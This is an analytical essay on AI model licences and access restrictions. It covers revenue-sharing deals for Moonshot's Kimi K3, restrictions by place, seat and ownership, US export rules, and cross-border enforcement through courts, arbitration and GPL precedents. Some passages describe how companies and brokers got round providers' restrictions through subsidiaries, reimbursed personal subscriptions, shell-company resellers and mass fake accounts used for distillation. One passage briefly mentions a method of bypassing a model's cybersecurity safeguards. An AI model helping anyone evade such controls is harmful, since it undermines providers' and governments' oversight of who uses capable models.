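The first announced deal came before the weights were released. On 20 July 2026 Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would share revenue with Moonshot from the tokens its customers use and from other joint work. It did not disclose the percentages. According to 字母榜, Reuters reported on 7 August that Moonshot was planning to ask large commercial users of K3 for up to 30%.

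Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported on 26 August, citing three people familiar with the early negotiations, that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. The two sides had not agreed how to divide the revenue, who would have access to which data, or how to audit the number of tokens used. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms.

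The parties must agree on what the percentage applies to before they can calculate Moonshot's share. The investor Guo Tao told China News Weekly, in *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026), that this would be central to the bargaining, and that 30% was probably Moonshot's opening position. Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3 through Amazon. Moonshot receives $30 if its 30% applies to the full amount. If Amazon first deducts $60 for processors and bandwidth, Moonshot receives 30% of the remaining $40, or $12.

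Amazon was the first of the three to add K3 to its own service with a reported revenue share. On 21 September, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) that K3 was available on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, and that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect. Payments depend on how much customers use the model. Alibaba's cloud business had reached a similar agreement. 钛媒体's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* said this was the first time a Chinese model company had supplied the big global cloud providers on these terms. Neither report gives the percentage, so we cannot tell how close Moonshot came to 30%.

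Less is known about the other two. Microsoft (2026) announced on 5 November that K3.1 Pro was coming to Foundry, and five days later announced the second route through Fireworks. A share for Moonshot is plausible, given the earlier talks, but unconfirmed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are also on Hugging Face for anyone to deploy. Moonshot can set new terms with each release, as it did between K2 and K3, so a host should read the licence for the version it runs. Databricks hosts K3 on its own platform in the United States and earns far more than $20 million a year, so it too needs an agreement under the K3 licence unless it is a certified partner.

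These deals are good evidence that a revenue threshold can get large companies to negotiate, even when its legal force is uncertain and its key term is undefined. They are weaker evidence that the companies expected to lose in court, because hosts also get other benefits from working with Moonshot. Modal, a hosting company, worked with it to support K3 on the day of release, DigitalOcean checked its installation against Moonshot's benchmarks, and Together AI's partnership extends to future open-weight models, as 腾讯科技 describes. A cloud company that sells to cautious corporate customers may also prefer a modest payment to arguing about its right to host the model.

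Once a host has signed, Moonshot can rely on a negotiated contract with that company instead of the public licence. This removes any doubt about whether the host accepted the terms and makes the doubts about copyright much less important. The contract can also define "affiliate" and give Moonshot a right to inspect the host's records, though the terms reported so far concern only money.

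## Restrictions by place, seat and ownership

Corporate groups also complicate licences that exclude foreign users, because a group can own companies in many countries and choose which one accepts the terms. A developer can define the excluded users by where they use the model, where they are based or who owns them. The same company is often excluded under one of these tests but not another.

### Place of use

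The Chinese internet company Tencent (2025) released its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 under a licence that covers the whole world, "excluding the territory of the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Any use in those places is "unlicensed and unauthorized". Tencent gives no reason in the licence for the exclusion, which presumably spares it from complying with local rules on AI and personal data.

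The user's nationality and owners are irrelevant. A French designer can use the model while she lives in Montreal, but a Canadian designer can't use it during a month in Lyon. Licensees also must not distribute or display outputs outside the Territory. A Montreal studio that makes a poster with the model and puts it up in a Paris metro station breaches the agreement, even though Tencent claims no rights in outputs. The licence doesn't settle whether a picture on a Canadian website counts as displayed in Paris if people there can see it. On the strictest reading, licensees couldn't post outputs on any ordinary website.

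The place of use is also unclear when the user and the computer are in different countries. If an engineer in Dublin sends prompts to a copy of the model in Virginia, the server copies the weights inside the Territory, but the images appear on a screen outside it, so the ban on displaying outputs probably applies.

Under the first lines of the licence, the agreement "does not apply" in the excluded places. Someone in Lyon who downloads the weights therefore has no permission to use them, but has arguably made no promise either. Tencent would have to rely on copyright, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights. Tencent has a better claim against the Montreal studio if the studio accepts the licence and later opens an office in Lyon.

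Tencent has since dropped the restriction for its main language model, Hy3, which it released in July under Apache 2.0 for developers worldwide (Tencent, 2026). An April preview had geographical limits that hindered its adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. In a discussion on Tencent's Hugging Face page, users thanked the company for removing the EU block, and one linked to the licence of an older model that still has it. A few comments are thin evidence, but they suggest that the term had kept some people away even though nobody could police it, since users who had ignored the block would have had little reason to be grateful.

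### Seat of the licensee

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) instead restricts use according to where the licensee is based. It withholds rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from anyone "domiciled in, or a company with a principal place of business in", the EU. The exclusion covers both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, since both are multimodal. The licence otherwise grants "worldwide" rights, so a company based in Texas can run Llama 4 on a server in Frankfurt.

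Meta's Irish company is the licensor for anyone based in Switzerland or the European Economic Area, which includes Norway as well as the EU. A Norwegian company gets its licence from the Irish company and can use the models, while a Danish company, which is in the EU, can't.

Meta doesn't define "principal place of business". In Hertz v. Friend (2010), a case about which courts may hear a lawsuit, the US Supreme Court interpreted the phrase as the place from which a company's senior officers direct it. On that reading, a Delaware company whose senior officers all work in Munich has its principal place of business in the EU. Registering a company outside the EU wouldn't be enough to avoid the restriction, because its senior officers would also have to direct it from outside the EU.

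According to Meta's FAQ, a company outside the EU may use the models even if an EU company owns it, but its EU-based affiliates may not take part in development or distribution. A non-EU company may also let developers in its own EU office work with the models. An employee who lives in the EU may use them for the company's work, but not for personal projects.

Under these answers, the legal form of a foreign office determines whether its staff can fine-tune Llama 4. Suppose a Texas company has forty engineers in Dublin. If they work for a branch, they are part of the Texas company and can fine-tune the model. If they work for an Irish subsidiary, they belong to an EU-based affiliate and can't, although the people, the work and the ultimate owner are the same. The company could solve this by employing the engineers directly, though it would need some advice on tax and employment law. The FAQ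 isn't part of the licence, but Meta would struggle to win a case against a company that had followed it.

The exemption for end users of finished products suggests that Meta doesn't mind Europeans using Llama 4, as long as a company based elsewhere builds the product. Tencent's licence is stricter. It exempts people who receive the model inside a finished product from its distribution rules, but still bans them from using the model outside the Territory.

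### Ownership of the user

Anthropic prohibited the use of its hosted Claude models in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control from" those regions, wherever they operate. The ban covers any organisation "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly", by "companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

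Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a company under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its office is abroad. It also worries that such companies will use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. If those are the risks, restricting by ownership makes more sense than restricting by place or seat, because being based in Singapore reduces neither risk.

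The word "headquartered" matters because a test based on place of registration or shareholders' nationality might miss Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Their listed parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands and have shareholders around the world, but their headquarters are in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shenzhen.

The 50% line counts only companies as owners, so it doesn't cover a Singapore start-up owned personally by three people who live in Shanghai. The broader reference to control might still cover it, but the announcement doesn't define "control" or "indirectly".

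### Five cases under each test

The three documents exclude different regions. To compare the tests themselves, suppose that each developer wanted to exclude the same region.

Suppose a German car maker owns a subsidiary in Ohio, and an American retailer owns one in Dublin. If a developer excluded the EU by place or seat, the Ohio company could use the model and the Dublin company couldn't. If it excluded companies with EU owners, the results would be reversed. Anthropic serves the EU, so in reality both can use Claude.

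A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group passes a place test if it uses the model in Singapore. It also passes a seat test if its managers run it from there and don't just forward instructions from Hangzhou, but it fails an ownership test.

Whether a 49% stake gives control depends on who holds the other shares. If a Chinese group holds 49% of a Singapore company and one local family holds 51%, the family can outvote the group. If two hundred small investors share the 51%, the Chinese group will probably win most votes. Neither stake exceeds Anthropic's 50% threshold, but the second company may well be under Chinese control. Anthropic would have to see the share register and any agreements between shareholders to tell the two cases apart.

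Contractors are a difficult case because an ownership test doesn't cover their clients. A locally owned software firm in Singapore could use Claude to write a payroll program for a bank in Shanghai. If the firm gave the bank's staff its password, it would break a separate ban on helping people in unsupported regions gain access. It is less clear whether the firm may type in the bank's questions and send back the answers. Under Meta's rules, a Texas contractor can build a Llama 4 product for a French publisher. The publisher can use the product as an end user but has no right to fine-tune the weights itself.

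The table supposes that the developer excludes the EU in the first two rows and China in the others.

| User | Place test | Seat test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US subsidiary of an EU group | Allowed in the US, though outputs may not go to the parent | Allowed | Excluded |
| EU subsidiary of a US group | Excluded in the EU | Excluded | Allowed |
| Singapore unit of a Chinese group | Allowed in Singapore | Allowed if managers run it from Singapore | Excluded |
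| Singapore company with a 49% Chinese shareholder | Allowed in Singapore | Allowed | Allowed, unless the 49% gives control |
| Singapore contractor for a Chinese firm | Allowed in Singapore, though outputs may not go to China | Allowed | Allowed, but may not pass on access |

### Counting indirect ownership

Suppose company A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C. Two common methods give different answers for how much of C belongs to A. Multiplying the stakes gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which is below Anthropic's threshold. The other method traces control link by link. A has a majority of the votes in B, so it can decide how B votes its 60% of C, and the whole 60% counts as A's, which puts C over the threshold.

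The gap between ownership and control grows with each layer. If A owns 51% of B, B owns 51% of C, and so on through five links, multiplying the stakes gives A only about 3.5% of the last company, but A can still appoint the directors at every level.

Tracing ownership link by link isn't always stricter than multiplying stakes. Suppose A owns 40% of C directly and 40% of B, which owns the other 60% of C. Multiplication gives A 40% plus 24%, or 64% of C. But A doesn't have a majority in B, so link-by-link tracing counts only its direct 40%. If a single shareholder holds the other 60% of B, it controls C through B, although A would receive most of C's profits if both companies paid them all out.

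Multiplying the stakes is a reasonable way to measure who receives the profits, while tracing shows who has the votes. Tracing fits Anthropic's rule better because the company's stated concern is control. A company with the 60–60 structure would therefore be unwise to rely on the 36% figure. Anthropic could settle the question by adding a sentence to the rule that specifies which method applies.

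### The US Treasury and Commerce rules

Under US sanctions rules, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC counts indirect ownership only through companies in which blocked persons together own at least 50%. In its first example, a blocked person owns 50% of Entity A, which owns 50% of Entity B. Entity B is blocked, although multiplying the two stakes would give only 25%.

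The Treasury's threshold of "50 percent or more" covers a 50/50 joint venture, which falls just outside Anthropic's "more than 50%". The Treasury also adds together the stakes of different blocked owners, so two blocked companies with 25% each are enough. Anthropic's plural "companies" suggests that it would add stakes too. But the Treasury's rule depends on ownership alone, whereas Anthropic can also exclude a company that a 49% shareholder controls.

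The Commerce Department applied the Treasury's standard to export controls in September 2025. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them controlled items. Until then, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless they were also listed. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, listed companies could evade the controls by creating new foreign companies. The department then had to find and list these one at a time.

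The new Affiliates Rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any company in which listed entities together own at least 50%. A listed entity's significant minority stake in a company, or board members shared between the two, is a "red flag" that calls for further checks. An exporter that can't determine how much of a customer listed entities own must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. Exporters are liable even for honest mistakes.

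That default is perhaps the most useful part of the rule for AI developers. The sale can't go ahead if the owner is unknown, so a customer gains nothing by hiding its ownership. Anthropic's announcement has no similar default, though a hosted provider can refuse customers whose owners it can't identify.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks before the Commerce Department suspended it for a year in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a listed company's legally distinct subsidiary is again outside the restrictions unless the department lists it separately. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, links the extension to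 trade talks between the two countries. On the same day, China extended the suspension of several of its own measures by two months. A government's ownership rule has far more force than a private one, but the government can also give it up in negotiations with another country.

### Subsidiaries, borrowed accounts and resale in 2026

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both suppliers confirmed it. The parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The sales were still lawful, because US export controls target particular entities and locations, and Singapore isn't a restricted location (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Google sold AI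 access to blacklisted China firms*). The Affiliates Rule wouldn't automatically have changed this, because it extends the Entity List, not the 1260H list.

OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but it defended letting companies with Chinese owners or managers use them in countries where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, adds that OpenAI doesn't treat a company's origin as the only factor. Google pointed out that its terms for Hong Kong and Singapore ban distillation, but conceded that restrictions based on geography alone are easy to get around.

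OpenAI had already cut off some of these customers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users the month before. OpenAI suspected them of distillation and had informed the US government.

Anthropic's stricter rule has been difficult to enforce. In July, the Financial Times reported that staff at Chinese companies, including the payments company Ant Group and TikTok's owner ByteDance, were still using Claude. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies reportedly gained access through foreign subsidiaries and a cloud company's service. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*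 (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by stepping up its detection of indirect access.

The ByteDance scheme shows a limit of any ownership test, which can't apply when the customer is an individual engineer with a personal subscription. Anthropic can still rely on its ban on use in China, but then it has to establish where the engineer is, which Google conceded is a weak point. Access through a cloud company creates another difficulty, because the cloud company deals with the customer directly and may know more about the customer's owners than Anthropic does.

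Anthropic told the Financial Times that no other frontier AI company "restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated outside China". If that is correct, a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary that is denied access to Claude under Anthropic's rule can buy from OpenAI or Google instead. The rule may still reduce Anthropic's own contribution to Chinese AI development, but it does much less to keep the group from using American AI in general.

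A resale market has also developed. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who obtain accounts in countries where Claude is available and sell access to engineers and academics in China. As platforms tightened their controls, some brokers reportedly set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts. Drawing on South Korea's Chosun newspaper and the technology publication The Information, the article reports that China has tens of thousands of resellers and that 6 of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building resell AI access. That building is in Haidian, the city's main technology district, so the count can't support a national estimate, and the market's size remains much less certain than its existence.

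A reseller can pass a simple ownership check by using a shell company with local owners on paper. The reseller's customers don't own the shell, so even perfect information about its shareholders might not show who is using the model. The provider also has to look at how customers use their accounts.

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of doing the same through 29 million exchanges from about 25,000 fake accounts. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and neither IANS nor The News International printed a reply from those companies. Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers, but it has to infer which company was behind the accounts.

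Such campaigns are difficult to detect partly because a single account would look unremarkable. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges in the first case and 1,160 in the second, which a programmer who uses Claude all day could easily reach. Anthropic therefore has to find what thousands of accounts have in common.

OpenAI could argue that its approach handles this better because a Singapore subsidiary with a contract in its own name is easier to watch than 25,000 fake accounts, and OpenAI could suspend Alibaba-affiliated users once it suspected them. Anthropic could reply that an openly accepted customer gets reliable access to the best models until somebody catches it, and that some uses, such as military planning, may be harder to recognise from their patterns than distillation. The 2026 reports show that OpenAI's monitoring didn't deter everyone and Anthropic's ban didn't keep everyone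 out, but they don't show which policy let more through.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

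Accounts of the reason for the order differ. Anthropic attributed it to concern about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. It described the problem as narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reports that a source told the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos 5.

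The government used the individual user's nationality, which none of the three private tests considers. A French engineer who works for an American company in Ohio, for example, is in a permitted place, and her employer has a permitted seat and permitted owners, but the order excluded her. Hosted providers usually know a customer's billing address and can ask about its owners, but they seldom know the citizenship of every employee who types a prompt. Citizenship is even harder to determine when a customer has built Claude into its own software and sends requests automatically.

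Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. It left older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 running. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The order avoided most of the legal doubts about private terms. The government didn't have to show that anyone had accepted a licence or that Anthropic owned copyright in the weights, and Anthropic couldn't make exceptions for good customers. But the order also had drawbacks that a targeted term doesn't have. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that such restrictions could hurt the whole American industry, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models.

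The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models itself or supplied them through companies it could instruct. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 in May, the government could have made it close the download page in June, but people abroad would have kept their copies.

### What each test can stop

A hosted provider can check a new customer's stated address and owners against public registers, and later monitor whether payments and requests come from the expected places. Anthropic already verifies users and blocks payments from Chinese banks. Such checks make it difficult for a well-known group to buy access openly through a subsidiary, which Anthropic's ownership rule was meant to prevent. They work less well against personal accounts and resellers, but a large company can't easily build a product on either, because the access may end suddenly.

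A publisher of open weights can question only people who download from its own page, and it cannot see who gets copies elsewhere. An ownership test would be nearly useless for open weights, since a subsidiary in Singapore could download the file and send it to its parent.

A seat test works somewhat better for weights, because companies usually announce their products and anyone can look up where a company is based. It mostly affects small firms. A German industrial group can have its American subsidiary build with Llama 4 and sell the finished product in Germany, as Meta's FAQ allows. A twelve-person Berlin start-up with no American subsidiary would have to move its management abroad to get the same rights.

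A restriction by place on model weights mainly stops people who read the licence and intend to obey it, such as a bank in Paris whose lawyers approve all its software. Stopping them may be all Tencent wanted, if its aim was to avoid European regulators. But such a restriction would do little to help a developer keep a dangerous model away from someone in Paris who means to misuse it.

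## Which country's court could enforce a licence

People speak of "jurisdiction shopping" when a company moves abroad to escape a licence, but the phrase runs together four separate questions:

1. Which law governs the contract? The parties can usually choose it.
2. Which law governs copyright? It is normally the law of the country where the owner claims protection, whatever the contract provides.
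3. Which court may hear the case?
4. Will the country where the defendant keeps its assets enforce the judgment?

Courts in different countries can decide the same dispute differently. Andrew Ainsworth, who had made the stormtrooper helmets for the first Star Wars film, later sold replicas from England, some of them to Americans. Lucasfilm sued him in California and won a $20 million default judgment. English courts refused to enforce it because Ainsworth had no presence in the United States and had not accepted the Californian court's jurisdiction. But in 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an English court could itself apply US copyright law to his American sales. His British sales were lawful because British copyright did not protect the helmets as sculptures.

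### What the licences choose

Meta, Alibaba and Tencent each name courts in or near their home jurisdictions in the licences below. The *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, from the Korean company LG, sends disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. The Abu Dhabi institute TII names no law or court in its licence for the Falcon weights (TII, 2024), although the terms of its Falcon phone app specify the law and courts of the United Arab Emirates.

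| Licence | Governing law | Who hears disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | California | Courts of California only |
| Qwen (text in ScanCode LicenseDB) | China | People's Courts in Hangzhou only |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | Hong Kong | Hong Kong courts only |
| EXAONE 1.2 (LG) | South Korea | One arbitrator, seated in Seoul |
| Falcon, December 2024 (TII) | Not named | Not named |
| Open RAIL-M (BigScience) | Not named | Not named |
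| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Not named | Not named |

If a contract names no law, the court works out which one applies. EU rules usually point to the country where the party providing the main performance is based, so a German judge would probably apply Chinese law to Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence. American courts weigh the contract's connections with each place. The licence also has no forum clause, but Moonshot can still sue a host in the host's own country, where the judgment needs no recognition by another country's courts.

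Meta's clause makes foreign users who accept the licence consent to being sued in California. Meta can therefore sue a company in Jakarta there, but it then has to win and take the judgment to an Indonesian court.

The wording of Meta's jurisdiction clause may also limit which courts it can use. In a 2009 case against AOL, the Ninth Circuit read "courts of Virginia" to mean the state's own courts, not federal courts in Virginia. Meta's licence refers to "the courts of California", so on the same reading Meta would have to bring contract claims in state court. Only federal courts can hear copyright infringement claims, so Meta would have to argue that those claims fall outside the clause.

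### Copyright stops at the border

If a licence chooses Californian law, that law governs the contract, but the choice doesn't extend US copyright to other countries. In Subafilms v. MGM-Pathé (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that a company did not infringe US copyright by authorising, from the United States, videocassette distribution that took place entirely abroad. If a manager in Texas tells a Singapore subsidiary to copy weights that are already in Singapore, Singapore's copyright law governs the copying.

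US law does apply to the first copy if somebody makes it unlawfully in Texas and then sends it to Singapore. The Ninth Circuit has allowed owners to recover profits that a defendant earned abroad by exploiting a copy made in the United States. Conduct abroad can also infringe US copyright if it delivers the work to Americans, as a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2018 in the case of a Polish broadcaster that streamed programmes from Poland to American viewers. That precedent would help little against a foreign model host, because the host's American customers receive answers, not the weights.

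In the EU, the parties to a licence can't choose which country's law decides whether someone has infringed copyright. A developer with users in thirty countries may therefore have thirty copyright claims, each open to doubt about whether local law protects the model's weights.

### The two Hague conventions

Two Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) treaties help the winner of a lawsuit enforce the judgment abroad. The 2005 convention applies to exclusive forum clauses, which Meta, Alibaba and Tencent use. LegaCarta's *Convention of 30 June 2005 on the Choice of Court Agreements*, a guide for traders, explains that courts other than the chosen one must decline the case, and that other member countries must recognise and enforce the chosen court's judgment. The treaty text in NUS Centre for International Law's *2005 Convention on Choice of Court Agreements* (2005) excludes agreements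 with consumers, such as hobbyists who run a model at home. It also excludes most claims for infringing patents and trade marks, but covers copyright.

HCCH's *Convention of 30 June 2005 on Choice of Court Agreements* (2025) lists 39 contracting parties as of November 2025, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Switzerland. The United States signed in 2009 and China in 2017, but neither had ratified it. The convention therefore does not help enforce judgments from the courts that model developers have chosen in California, Hangzhou or Hong Kong. Developers could get that help by naming the courts of London or Singapore instead.

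The second treaty, HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), covers many judgments where the parties had no forum clause. It also covers non-exclusive clauses, which allow a party to sue in the named court without ruling out others (HSF Kramer, *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK*, 2025). The wording does not always make clear whether a clause is exclusive. Davis Polk (2026) describes a Hong Kong decision under which a clause that seems only to permit litigation in mainland China may be exclusive if the commercial and regulatory context strongly favours the mainland court.

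The 2019 convention excludes intellectual property, so a developer can't use it to enforce a judgment for copyright infringement. A judgment on a contract may qualify, but a copyright dispute within the case can make it harder to enforce. Suppose a developer sues a host for $3 million in unpaid licence fees. The host argues that it owes nothing because nobody owns copyright in weights, but the judge rejects this defence and orders payment. The convention still applies if copyright came up only as a preliminary question, but a foreign court may refuse to enforce the judgment to the extent that it was based on the copyright ruling.

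A judgment can qualify under the convention if the defendant had a branch in the country where the court sat and the claim arose from that branch's activities. The branch must be "without separate legal personality", so if a group trades through a local subsidiary, the developer can't use this route against the parent.

According to HCCH's list, the 2019 convention applied at the end of 2025 in every EU member except Denmark, and in the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Uruguay. Albania, Montenegro and Andorra were due to follow in 2026. The United States had signed the convention but not ratified it, and China was not on the list.

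### Enforcement without a treaty

Someone who wins a judgment in the United States or China and wants to enforce it in the other country has to rely on that other country's own law. Most American states have a statute for enforcing foreign money judgments. Chinese courts look for a treaty or for reciprocity, meaning that the other country's courts would enforce a comparable Chinese judgment. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, counts 39 countries that have judicial assistance treaties with China, and 23 court decisions on recognizing judgments between the United States and China. A federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment against the helicopter maker Robinson in 2009, and a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017.

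These cases show that enforcement is possible, but neither was about intellectual property. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that made reciprocity easier to establish, but it expressly excluded intellectual property cases. Meta would have a better chance of enforcing a judgment in China if it were for money owed under a contract than if it were for copying.

Tencent's choice of Hong Kong makes more sense given where Hong Kong judgments can be enforced. Since January 2024, Hong Kong and mainland China have had a broad arrangement for enforcing each other's civil judgments, so Tencent could enforce a Hong Kong judgment against a licensee's assets in Shenzhen. Enforcing one against a licensee in Texas would depend on Texas law.

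### Why arbitral awards travel better

More than 170 countries, including the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, have joined the New York Convention of 1958. Under the convention, their courts enforce arbitral awards made in other member countries. The courts do not rehear the case and can refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate, a seriously unfair procedure or a conflict with public policy.

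LG's clause uses this system by referring disputes to the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board, with one arbitrator, hearings in English and the rules in force when the case begins. A claim filed today would fall under the January 2026 rules, which Chambers' *International Arbitration 2026* (2026) describes as a comprehensive revision. If LG won an award in Seoul against a company in Shenzhen or San Francisco, it could ask the local court to enforce the award under the convention. Meta could not rely on a comparable treaty to enforce a Californian judgment in Shenzhen.

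But arbitration requires an agreement to arbitrate. LG treats downloading or using the model as acceptance of all its terms, including the arbitration clause. A court asked to enforce an award would look for a written agreement, so doubts about whether a user accepted a public licence matter here too. An arbitrator also has no power over people who never agreed, such as the user's customers.

Fees are another obstacle, since a single arbitrator may cost more than the licensor could recover for a small breach. Arbitration is better suited to a signed contract between large companies. Moonshot could include an arbitration clause in its revenue-sharing agreements with cloud companies, even though its public licence has none.

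### What courts have ordered under the GPL

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the closest precedent for enforcing a public licence in several countries. It lets anyone use and change a program, but distributors must pass on the licence and make the source code available. Like the Kimi K3 licence, it doesn't specify which country's law governs it or which court should hear disputes.

Harald Welte, a German programmer who worked on the Linux firewall software, brought the best-known early cases. In 2004 a Munich court upheld a preliminary injunction that barred the German subsidiary of Sitecom, a Dutch maker of network equipment, from distributing the firewall software in its routers unless it complied with the GPL. The court held that a distributor who broke the terms lost its permission and infringed copyright. In 2006 a Frankfurt court made D-Link's German company reimburse Welte for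 his legal costs and for buying and examining a device. The following year he won in Munich against Skype, then based in Luxembourg, over an internet phone it sold to German customers.

In each of these cases, Welte sued in the country where the product was on sale, under that country's copyright law. A ban on German sales was enough to hurt the defendant, so Welte didn't need to enforce a judgment abroad. His first order was an interim measure, which would have been hard to enforce in another country. Even the later 2019 Hague convention does not treat interim measures as judgments.

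German courts have not always ruled for the licensor. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the American company VMware in Hamburg over its use of Linux code. He lost in 2016 because he had not shown exactly which of his own contributions VMware had used, and his appeal failed in 2019.

The French case took far longer, lasting more than a decade. Entr'ouvert, a small software company, offered a login library called Lasso under the GPL, or under a paid licence for those who didn't want to comply with the GPL. Orange, the telecoms group, used Lasso in a government web portal without meeting the GPL's terms. Entr'ouvert sued, and the lower courts held that it could claim only for breach of contract, not for copyright infringement. France's highest civil court overturned that in 2022. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found infringement and ordered Orange to pay sums including €500,000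 for lost income and €150,000 for moral damage.

In 2021, a Shenzhen court in China ruled for Luohe, whose Android program VirtualApp was available under the GPL. The defendants had built an app on it without releasing their source code. The court treated the GPL as a contract whose breach ended the permission to copy, and ordered the defendants to stop and pay 500,000 yuan, then about $77,000. In 2023, the Supreme People's Court rejected another defendant's argument that it could copy a program freely because the program's owner had violated the GPL. By the same reasoning, a company that fine-tunes a model and leaves out the original notices might still be able to sue someone who copies its version.

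These cases are encouraging for enforcing terms on distribution. A developer could bring a similar claim against a German company that ships a Llama model inside a device without the agreement or the required label. Open RAIL-M and Kimi K3 have no forum clause, but that should not prevent such a claim. Hellwig's difficulty might be smaller for weights, because one company usually trains the whole file, so a court would not have to separate the contributions of thousands of volunteers.

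However, the GPL claimants all relied on copyright in code that people had written, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. The GPL also leaves users free to run a program for any purpose, so none of these courts had to decide whether a licence could forbid surveillance or disinformation. And the defendants were ordinary businesses that could lose sales in the country where the claimant sued. A developer can't count on that when the user is a government or a fraudster who sells nothing under his own name.

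### ChatBIT and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 2 13B model. Their paper, published that June, had six authors from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited military use and espionage.

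Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and breached its policy. It also played down the importance of one outdated American model, given how much China was investing in AI. A few days later it announced an exception to the military ban, allowing US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Meta announced no lawsuit against the researchers.

A lawsuit would have been difficult. If someone with authority accepted the licence for the academy, Californian law governed the contract and the parties had agreed to take disputes to California's courts. If the researchers got the weights elsewhere, there may have been no contract. Any copying in China fell under Chinese copyright law.

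Meta would then have had to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally can't hear claims against another country's government. US law makes an exception for commercial activity, and the Supreme Court held in a 1992 case about Argentine bonds that whether an act is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. Meta could have argued that private companies download and fine-tune chatbots every day. The academy could have answered that Meta was really complaining about military intelligence work, a typical state activity. Meta would also have needed to show a sufficient link with the United States. If the conduct took place in China, Meta would have had to show a direct effect in the United States, where it had lost no payment.

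Accepting the forum clause might waive immunity, but probably only if the person who clicked had authority to waive it. A researcher who downloads a model for a paper is unlikely to have that authority.

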